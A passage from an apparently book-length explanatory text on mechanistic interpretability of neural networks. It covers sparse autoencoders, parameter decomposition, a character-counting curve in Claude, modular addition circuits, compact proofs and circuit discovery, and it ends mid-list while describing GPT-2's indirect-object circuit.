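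If the hypothesis is true, an investigator can use directions, rather than units, as parts. But the investigator does not start with a list of a trained network's features, as they would with the memories in a Hopfield network.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover this list from the activations alone. It works in four steps:

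1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record a layer's activation vector a at each position.
2. For each feature on a long list, the autoencoder calculates a strength fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ). Here eᵢ · a is a weighted sum of the activations, and bᵢ is a constant.
3. It reconstructs the activations as â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where c is a constant vector and each direction dᵢ has length 1.
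4. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, scaled by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than the layer has units could simply copy the activations.

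In the two-unit layer, the penalty is lower for an autoencoder that has learned the right directions. When only feature 2 is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the three true directions can reconstruct them with a single strength of 1, so its penalty is λ. One that has learned left, right, up and down needs 0.5 of left and 0.87 of up, so its penalty is 1.37λ.

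The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. If the true strength is 1 and the autoencoder finds the right direction but gives it a strength of f, the total loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.1, the autoencoder therefore gives a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

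Researchers then examine the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, often with the help of another language model.

### What the features are like

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer as more than 4,000 features. Many of the features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. Grindrod looked up the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* that contains the phrase "growing grim". Only four features were noticeably active. They responded to forms of "grow", verbs ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs connected with the body. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, and most words activate more features.

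Researchers soon used the method to extract 34 million features from a version of Anthropic's model Claude. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers pushed Claude's activations far enough in that feature's direction, the model talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the direction affects what the model does, although Grindrod points out that the push had to be stronger than anything that normally occurs.

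Later tests showed that the features leave out something the model uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 that replaced one layer's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Models improve slowly late in training, so the loss of accuracy was smaller than this figure may suggest, but replacing a single layer was enough to cause it.

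Which features are on the list also depends on how long the researchers make it. Suppose a text may mention a circle or a square in red, blue or green. A short list might have five features, one for each shape and colour, and a blue square would activate two of them. A list of six could have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and would need only one at a time. The penalty favours the longer list, even though the shorter one divides the task into simpler parts. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders have features that can be split into those of smaller ones, and that smaller autoencoders miss features that would improve their reconstructions. They concluded that there is no privileged list. Grindrod considers this conclusion preliminary because it relies mainly on two autoencoders.

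The sparsity penalty can also distort general features. If an autoencoder has a feature for the name "Lily", it can lower the penalty by narrowing its feature for women's names to exclude "Lily". The newer Matryoshka autoencoder reduces both problems by training some groups of features to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar dependence in transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When they increased the number of available features from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number in use grew almost in proportion. An investigator therefore cannot count a network's parts by counting the features these methods find.

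### Counting characters on a curve

Some features need several dimensions rather than a single direction, as Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can tell where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, each line holds up to 50 characters and the last has reached 42. The model writes the next word if it is "tin" but starts a new line if it is "aluminum", which does not fit. To do this, it has to count characters, although its input consists of tokens, which do not show how many characters they contain.

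The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features that varied with the position in the line. They found ten among 10 million. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65. They then averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features mark points along this curve, and the model represents the counts in between by mixing neighbouring features.

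A simpler test, predicting the count from a weighted sum of the activations, would have missed the curve. The weighted sum accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count even though the counts did not lie on a straight line. Placing 150 counts on a line would require either a huge range of activations or gaps too small to tell neighbouring counts apart.

The curve also lets an attention head compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head measures relevance by multiplying two vectors' corresponding numbers and adding the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 with a width of 50 and 3,600 with a width of 80, even though the wider line has much more room left.

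Now suppose both quantities lie on a circle of radius 1, with 2° for each character. The count of 45 is at 90°, and the widths of 50 and 80 are at 100° and 160°. A head that rotates the count by 10° lines it up with the width of 50, for a score of 1. The width of 80 is still 60° away and scores 0.5. The head therefore responds most when about five characters remain, whatever the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in the model that do this on the real curves. Several heads with different rotations could together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which a single head could not do. The model then combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a threshold on a weighted sum can separate words that fit from words that don't.

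Experiments supported this account. Removing the six dimensions that represent the count worsened the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Replacing the count with another value changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

No single head produces the count. Each of the main heads in the first layer contributes an almost straight line, and only their sum is curved. Five of these heads account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%. The capacity to count is therefore spread over many components, but it still has a definite place in the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues call the splitting of one quantity into many features a "complexity tax", which the curve reduces.

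### Whether features count against holism

Philosophers have also asked whether autoencoders undermine holism about language models. Holism is the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. On Grindrod's version, a word's meaning depends on which words are its nearest neighbours, not on its exact position, so models with different numbers of dimensions can represent the same meanings.

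Features suggest instead that the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Autoencoders reconstruct activations by adding features together, but Grindrod argues that this does not guarantee that the features are parts of the word's meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the columns could be reused in other words, but none of them would be part of a word's meaning.

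Grindrod also argues that actual features do not look like basic meanings. A random sample of features from Google's Gemma 2 2B includes ones for references to salt, air conditioning systems, pilots' credentials and the "namespace" keyword in computer code. Grindrod takes a further, older objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else should be a possible meaning by itself, but it is hard to say what it could be. The problem is worse for features because they come in degrees, and it is unclear what half of "royal" would mean.

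Grindrod concludes that features belong alongside words in the network of similar meanings, not underneath them. This view requires features to be countable. Grindrod thinks it unlikely that a meaningful feature lies halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning, even though there are infinitely many directions between any two features.

The character counts are an exception, because a point halfway between the features centred on 45 and 55 characters represents a count of about 50. Grindrod accepts that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may vary continuously, so the network of meanings can be at most partly discrete.

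Even if Grindrod is right, the holist argument against decomposition gains no support, because an explanation of what a model can do does not need parts that are basic meanings. A feature for words ending in "-ing" may not be part of what "grow" means, but it could help the model continue a sentence grammatically. But the paper analogy does apply to functional decomposition. Adding up features to reproduce the activations does not show that the network uses those features, so researchers also need to intervene on them.

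### Dividing the weights

Even a complete list of features would describe a network's states without identifying what computes them. An autoencoder might show that a "Texas" feature becomes active when a prompt mentions Dallas, but not which weights activate it. Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights themselves. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the weights are the natural place to look if training encodes a network's mechanisms directly in them.

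Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They illustrate it with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The stored fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but it should correspond to one component of the weights. Deleting that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise. In their method, the components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

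The two-unit layer has six weights, two for each feature, and these three pairs are its natural components. If only feature 1 is present, the network multiplies the other two pairs by zero, so a researcher can delete either or both without changing the output.

The first method was expensive because each component was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by splitting each matrix of weights W into very simple components:

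W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + UₙVₙᵀ.

Component i measures how much of the direction Vᵢ is present in the incoming activations and writes a proportional amount of the direction Uᵢ. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

An auxiliary network estimates how important each component is for a given input, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for indispensable. The training program then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1. A component with an importance of 0.2 may lose up to 80% of its strength, and one with an importance of 1 loses nothing. Training minimises a weighted total of three quantities:

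- the difference between the sum of the components and the original weights
- the change in the network's output when the program weakens the components in this way
- the importance of all the components, each raised to a fixed power and added up.

The last quantity plays the role of the sparsity penalty. It pushes importance scores towards 0, but giving a low score to a component the network needs will damage the output.

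The researchers tested the method on toy networks. One network stored five features in two units. The method could use up to 20 components but used only five, which matched the five true directions almost exactly. Another network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method divided the neurons' incoming weights into 100 components, one for each function. Each component used many neurons, so these parts have clear functions but do not correspond to single units.

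One difficulty is that the two methods divided the same network's outgoing weights differently. Braun and colleagues' method split them into about 100 components, whereas the newer method treated them as a single block. The researchers had not known beforehand which answer to expect. They favour the single block because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly.

### Decomposing a language model

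In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their main change was to search for the most damaging way to weaken the components rated unnecessary, as well as trying random ways. This guards against a trivial solution in which each training text has its own component, which produces the right output for that text and is rated unnecessary for all others. Such a solution would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. But if the unnecessary components may be present in any combination, thousands of them will interfere with one another and ruin the output.

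The researchers divided 24 weight matrices into components, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The method used 9,972 components, and an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different selections of components. The last column gives the point in the original training at which the model made equally large errors.

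| Components kept | Average error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small set of components thus preserves much, but not all, of the model's ability. The figures are similar to the 10% for GPT-4, but they come from replacing nearly all of a far smaller model, whereas the GPT-4 figure comes from replacing one layer.

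The components fall well short of the requirement that researchers can remove any combination of unnecessary ones. After a 20-step search for the most damaging combination, the model's predictions differed from the originals by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because the search can exploit tiny effects of many unused components, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

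Some components work across several attention heads. In the model's second layer, for example, a pair of components directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Deleting one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while deleting most other components of the same matrix hardly affected it. An investigator who treated heads as the parts would have found the same function in several heads.

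Parameter decomposition assumes less than an autoencoder about how a network represents things. Autoencoders and transcoders replace part of the model with a wider network of a different design, which may perform computations that the original could not. Parameter components add up to the original weights, so any selection of them is a network that the original design allows. The number of components in use also stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied over an eightfold range. The method still assumes that the weights can be divided into a sum, that each input needs only a few components, and that simple components of this form are the right ones.

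### Editing and larger models

If a component really reads one direction and writes another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested this on a 12-layer model in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. To save computing power, they looked only for the components that process two lines of Python code and grouped the remaining weights into a single component. The model normally completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd".

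Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 components, some specific to one of the two lines. Deleting the components specific to one line erased that line's completion and left the other intact, with almost no effect on other text. They then chose two pairs of components and swapped what the two components in each pair wrote. The model now completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They tried no other pairs, and the training had not optimised the components for swapping. This is therefore strong evidence that these components do what the decomposition implies, although memorised two-letter completions are an easy case.

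Bushnaq and colleagues' method has been less successful in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix each from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. To test whether each component was active on a coherent kind of text, they gave a language model four examples that activated the component and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was correct 20% of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for guessing.

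Cao and colleagues' own method did much better, scoring 62% and 57%. It finds features in the activations and components in the weights at the same time, and makes each component active only when its matching feature is. It also gave more precise control over the model. When they deleted the components linked to a chosen feature in Qwen, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random components. With the earlier method, the effect was no more concentrated than when they deleted random components.

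To achieve this improvement, the new method again assumes that activations consist of sparse features, and it drops the requirement that unnecessary components can be removed in any combination. Picking out the odd text also tests only whether a component is active in a coherent set of situations, not whether the network computes with it.

### From components to computations

Components of the weights come closer to an explanation than features do, because they specify what information a step reads and writes. But adding components does not describe what happens when their results reach a nonlinear function. For example, the weights of the exclusive-or network's second unit, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), divide exactly into a component that reads x1 and one that reads x2. When both inputs are on, h2 is 1, but deleting either component reduces it to 0. The components show which inputs reach the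 unit, but we also need the threshold to explain why it responds only when both are on.

For h2 this takes one line of arithmetic. Nobody has done the same for most of the components in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues draw diagrams of how strongly components influence one another, but acknowledge that the diagrams alone are not enough to calculate the model's output. Their early results suggest that components may combine in fairly simple ways at the nonlinear steps, though the researchers consider this far from certain.

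The account of line breaking goes further by dividing the capacity into counting characters, finding the width of the line, working out how much room is left and comparing this with the length of the next word. It also shows how attention heads carry out the comparison by rotating one curve to match another. This is a functional decomposition by Cummins's standard, and its parts are neither neurons nor single features. Finding it took a great deal of work, and Gurnee and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to concepts that, unlike a count, have no obvious scale.

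Features were still essential to the discovery. The researchers had first tried to study line breaking without them, testing the activations for quantities they expected the model to use. They made little progress because the model does not represent those quantities cleanly. The overlapping features led them to the right quantities.

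## Modular addition: a capacity spread over hundreds of neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues could not yet explain how most components of a language model combine at its nonlinear steps. Researchers have explained one such step in a much smaller network, where hundreds of neurons carry it out together. The network performs modular addition: it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. People use a modulus of 12 when they work out that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59.

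Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition and found that they convert addition into rotation about a circle. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), called this method the clock and described a second one, the pizza, in networks with a slightly different design. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, point out that both groups left the layer of neurons as a black box, without explaining how the neurons compute its output, although Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Nanda's group described the layer's inputs and outputs, and Zhong's group confirmed what the layer does by running it on every possible input.

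### Adding with angles

Yip and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that uses the pizza method with a modulus of 59. Its attention heads always give the two numbers equal weight, which leaves the nonlinear work to the neurons. The researchers trained it on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs until it answered every pair correctly, including those it had not seen. The method has four steps:

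1. Place the two numbers, a and b, on a circle divided into 59 equal parts.
2. Average their coordinates to find the point halfway between them.
3. Double the angle of that point.
4. Score each possible answer c by how close its own angle is to the doubled angle.

For 40 and 30, the angles are about 244° and 183°. Their midpoint is 213.5°, and doubling it gives 427°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 67°, the angle of 11.

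The network does this on four circles at once, each with its own frequency. At frequency f, adding 1 to a number moves it f/59 of the way round, an angle of ω = 2πf/59. The score for answer c from one circle is

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other. The second factor is largest when c is correct.

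A single circle barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 is 60/59 of a turn away, so it lands almost on the correct angle and its second factor is 0.994 instead of 1. At frequency 18, the same answer lands almost opposite the correct angle, and its second factor is −0.987. The network also uses frequencies 21 and 22. If all four circles counted equally, the right answer would total 4, an answer off by 5 would total 0.85, and no wrong answer would exceed 1.9.

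### One rectangle per neuron

The neurons carry out the third step, doubling the angle. Yip and colleagues found that the weights into most neurons follow a wave of a single frequency, and the weights out follow a wave of the same frequency. The 512 neurons fall into four groups by frequency. Neurons in a group differ mainly in phase, which is how far their wave is shifted. Unexpectedly, the phase of each neuron's output wave is almost exactly twice the phase of its input wave.

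A neuron with input phase φ has an activation proportional to ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)), if we ignore the distance factor, which is the same for the whole group. The neuron multiplies this activation by cos(ωc + 2φ) and adds the result to the score of answer c.

Now plot that product as a curve over all phases from −π to π. Each neuron supplies the height of the curve at one phase. If the size of its weights matches the gap between its neighbours' phases, its contribution is the area of a rectangle, and the group's total approximates the area under the curve. That area is an integral with an exact value:

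∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The left side contains half the angle of a + b, and the right side contains the whole angle. Adding up the neurons therefore doubles the angle, although no single neuron does.

The simplest case is a + b = c = 0, where the curve is ReLU(cos φ) cos 2φ and the exact area is 2/3, or about 0.667. Suppose a group has 8 or 16 neurons with equally spaced phases, starting at 0. The table lists the height each neuron supplies.

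| Phase | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 and 16 |
| 22.5° and −22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 each | 16 only |
| 45° and −45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 8 and 16 |
| 67.5° and −67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 each | 16 only |
| 90° and −90° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 8 and 16 |

Neurons with phases beyond 90° in either direction are inactive. With 8 neurons, each rectangle has a width of 2π/8 = 0.785, and the total is

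0.785 × 1 = 0.785.

With 16 neurons the width is 0.393, and the total is

0.393 × (1 + 2 × 0.653 − 2 × 0.271) = 0.693.

With 32 neurons the total is 0.673, so the error falls from 18% to 4% to 1%. For an answer on the opposite side of the circle, every height changes sign, so 16 neurons give it a total of −0.693.

In the trained network, Yip and colleagues compared each group's sum with the exact integral for every input. The error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size.

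### A guarantee that is cheaper than running every input

Those measurements show that the integral describes the layer's output well, but a list of the outputs for all 3,481 pairs would describe it perfectly without explaining it. Yip and colleagues therefore adopted a stricter standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Under this standard, an explanation must support a guarantee about the network's behaviour on all inputs, and checking the guarantee must take less computation than running the network on each of them.

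Gross and colleagues developed the standard on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Proving this by brute force required running all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers examined the weights and found that the attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. Using part of this knowledge, they needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95%. A proof that used more of their understanding took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70%, because the simplified account leaves out small effects in the real network.

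This test separates explanation from redescription because someone who has found real structure can infer many cases from a few, instead of checking every case as they would with only a list of outputs. The test also makes precise the worst case that Creel takes from Marr, in which no description of many simultaneous processes is simpler than the processes themselves. For such a system, establishing any informative guarantee would take at least as much computation as running the system on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the test as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

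The guarantee for the modular addition network depends on the curve never having a slope steeper than 2. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve can therefore differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these largest possible errors gives a single limit that holds for all values of a, b and c. The number of steps needed to compute this limit grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, or 512 + 59. Running the network on every pair of inputs requires 3,481 × 512 neuron activations, about 1.8 million.

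| Frequency | Measured error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

These limits are informative, because guessing zero for every integral would give an error of 100%, but they are still about ten to twenty times the measured errors. For the 32 equally spaced neurons, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.62, while the error in the worked example is 0.006. The limits are so loose because the proof has to assume that all the rectangles err in the same direction, when in fact a rectangle that is too tall on one side of its phase is usually too short on the other. Yip and colleagues say they do not know how to account for this cancellation without much computation. Their guarantee also leaves out some smaller contributions, such as the neurons' biases, so it does not yet cover the network's complete output.

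### The other 150 networks

Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from different random starting weights. Of the 151 networks, including the original, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. The researchers analysed the 358 frequency groups in those 100 networks. In 295 groups, or 82%, the measured errors were all below 0.1, and the median guaranteed limit for these groups was 47% of what guessing zero would give. The account therefore fits most of the networks, but the detailed tests cover only the two-thirds with perfectly matched frequencies.

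Yip and colleagues also corrected the earlier description of the pizza method, which implied that the network's scores should shrink when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. A formula without this shrinkage fitted the scores better, accounting for 98% of their variation, compared with 86% for the formula that included it. They traced the difference to a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually with double the main frequency. This wave raises the correct answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, where the main wave is weakest.

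### Changing what the neurons compute

The integral account also implies that half of ReLU is irrelevant to the main calculation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part of the integral is exactly zero. An experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers trained a network with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still answered every pair correctly. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level expected from guessing. Only the functions that worked have a part that is the same for x and −x. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original outputs, because the network was never trained with these functions.

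He and colleagues also worked out what happens if the neurons square their input. Each neuron's contribution to an answer then has three terms. One is the useful signal, cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is the same for every phase. The other two vary with the phase and cancel across neurons when the phases are spread evenly. They compare this to a majority vote in which each voter has a different bias.

If every frequency is present and the phases are balanced, the scores can be calculated exactly. For 3 + 5 with a modulus of 23, the answer 8 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all others score −1, up to a common multiplier. The distance factor raises the scores of 6 and 10 because they equal 3 + 3 and 5 + 5.

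With a squaring activation, three evenly spaced phases per frequency are enough for exact cancellation. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so it needs more phases for a good approximation. The number of neurons that must work together therefore depends on the activation function the designers chose as well as on the task.

### Random phases

Wang, Yao and colleagues proved in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) that the phases do not have to be evenly spaced. They considered ReLU neurons with two random input phases, one for each number, and an output phase equal to the sum of the two. On average, such a neuron contributes 0.135 × cos(ω(a + b − c)) to the score of answer c. This average contribution is highest when c is the correct answer. As the number of neurons grows, the random deviations average out, and the probability of a correct answer tends to 1.

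The proof shows that a large enough population can add without any coordination among the neurons' phases, but it does not explain why a few hundred neurons are enough. For a modulus of 59, its formula guarantees a 99% chance of a correct answer only with more than a billion neurons, because it allows for one wrong answer scoring almost as high as the right one at every frequency.

The phases in Yip and colleagues' main network are hardly more regular than random ones. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049, and these two numbers would be about equal for random phases. The average gap implies a group of about 116 neurons. The sum of 116 neurons with random phases and equal weights would typically miss the integral by about 30%, far more than the 5% the researchers measured. Differences in weight can make up for the uneven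 spacing, because a neuron where phases are sparse can have larger weights and so supply a wider rectangle.

### How the groups work together

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) looked for a description that covers more kinds of network. Their paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91, which is 7 × 13. For example, if the first two remainders are 3 and 10, the number's remainder after division by 91 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

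A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be divided up this way, but McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version of the same method. At frequency 12, numbers 5 apart score almost the same, so that group of neurons narrows the answer to a loose set of candidates spaced 5 apart. Groups with other frequencies give high scores to other sets, and the correct answer stands out because it is the only one that scores highly in every group. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to make the correct answer stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern. They tested networks with up to four layers, whereas Yip and colleagues explained only one layer.

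Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, applied a similar approach to the clock and the pizza. They trained 703 networks for each of four designs and treated all the neurons of one frequency as a single object. In both the clock and the pizza designs, the inputs to each such group formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of their variation. The researchers concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm and that the clock, as first described, does not arise naturally in practice. Studying neurons or weights one at a time had made the networks look more different than they were.

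### How training produces the waves

Networks trained on modular addition often show grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that this sudden improvement results from a gradual process. The circular method grows stronger while the network still relies on memory, and training later removes the memorised answers. To track this process, researchers analyse the finished network and then look for the same structure in copies saved earlier in training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this technique most completely. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of the neurons' variation that depends only on the sum of the two inputs.

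Researchers have also begun to explain why the neurons learn waves. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network that squares its neurons' inputs and learns the waves one at a time, beginning with the strongest. Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the statistics of the training examples, without examining a trained network. They then used their theory to predict a different set of patterns for another task, applying exclusive-or to the matching binary digits of two numbers below 64, and the trained neurons developed those patterns. An investigator could use such a theory to work out a network's likely parts before examining it.

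### What kind of explanation this is

At the level of the whole network, this is a functional decomposition of the kind Cummins describes. Placing numbers on a circle, averaging, doubling an angle and comparing angles are all simpler than modular addition and different from it in kind, and their order matters. Each frequency also has its own group of neurons.

Within a group, the neurons' contributions to a score add up, so this step has an exact linear decomposition for any given input. An integral that describes the whole group, without referring to any particular neuron, explains why the contributions' total doubles an angle, which a list of the 116 contributions does not.

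A neuron matters to the group only as a sample of the curve. In the example with 16 neurons, removing the one at phase 0° lowers the total from 0.693 to 0.301, while removing the one at 45° changes nothing. These effects depend on a + b, because changing it shifts the curve along the row of neurons. In a group of 116, a neuron of average width supplies at most about 8% of the signal, and its neighbours could replace it if their weights grew to compensate. An investigator who studied each neuron by itself would find a wave with a certain phase. The capacity can still be decomposed, but contrary to atomism, that phase has a purpose only in relation to the rest of the group.

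Haugeland expected that equations might explain some capacities better than a division into components that exchange messages. Both kinds of explanation are necessary here, because the division into steps identifies what the neurons have to compute and the integral explains how they compute it.

### Why the task may flatter the method

Modular addition is unusually easy to explain. Mathematicians already had an exact theory of the task, including the waves and the trigonometric identities, so the researchers could recognise what they found. Wang and colleagues' derivation depends on the regularity of the addition table, in which every sum occurs equally often. Nobody has a comparable theory of translation. The network does only modular addition, so its neurons do not have to support unrelated capacities. Because there are only 3,481 inputs, the researchers could compare every approximation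 with the true answer.

Some experimenters also made choices that favoured a clear result. He et al. trained mainly on the complete addition table, partly because this made the networks easier to interpret. They also used many neurons, which they said was unnecessary for learning the task but helped greatly in understanding it. Yip et al. chose a design with fixed attention. They describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and think it needs automated tools before it can have any practical use.

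Guarantees are also harder to obtain for larger networks, because small unexplained errors can build up from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues met this problem in a one-layer network with no MLP neurons. When they approximated several of its weight matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee.

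## How much of a language model's behaviour circuits explain

Unlike the network trained on modular addition, a language model has many capacities. To explain one of them, researchers usually start by looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that is responsible for that capacity.

### Finding and testing a circuit

The parts may be attention heads, MLP layers, single neurons or features. Whichever they choose, researchers usually work in five steps:

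1. They write many prompts that call for the capacity, and pair each with an altered prompt that lacks whatever the capacity depends on.
2. They run the model on an original prompt, but replace one part's activation with its activation on the altered prompt. This kind of ablation is called activation patching.
3. They measure how much the output changes, for instance in the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers.
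4. They keep the parts whose replacement changes the output most.
5. They replace all the other parts at once, and check whether the ones they kept can still do the task.

Researchers can also patch a single connection, so that only one later part receives the altered activation. This is called path patching, and it shows where a part sends its information.

Large models have too many connections to patch one by one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, describes a faster method that estimates the effect of every connection at once. The method needs two runs of the model and one calculation of how sensitive the output is to each activation. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, so it can miss interactions.

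The last of the five steps tests whether the circuit is sufficient. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers generally choose the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same threshold to the model's probabilities over all possible next tokens. If replacing every part shifts those probabilities by 5 units on average, a circuit passes if replacing everything outside it shifts them by no more than 1.

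A sufficient circuit may still be unnecessary, because other parts of the model might do the same job. Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary by removing it and leaving the rest of the model in place. Even if a circuit passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity, researchers still have to work out what each part does before they have a functional decomposition.

The usual procedure also assumes that the model uses a single mechanism for all the prompts. If it uses one mechanism for half of them and another for the rest, scores averaged over all the prompts will mix the two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then keeps the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits.

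### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model uses them to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found these heads by working backwards from the model's output. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong name in 99.3% of their sentences, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

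Their explanation starts from a simple procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They then matched the steps to groups of heads:

- **Detecting the repetition.** Several heads respond to the second "John" and pass on the position of the first.
- **Discarding the repeated name.** Four heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
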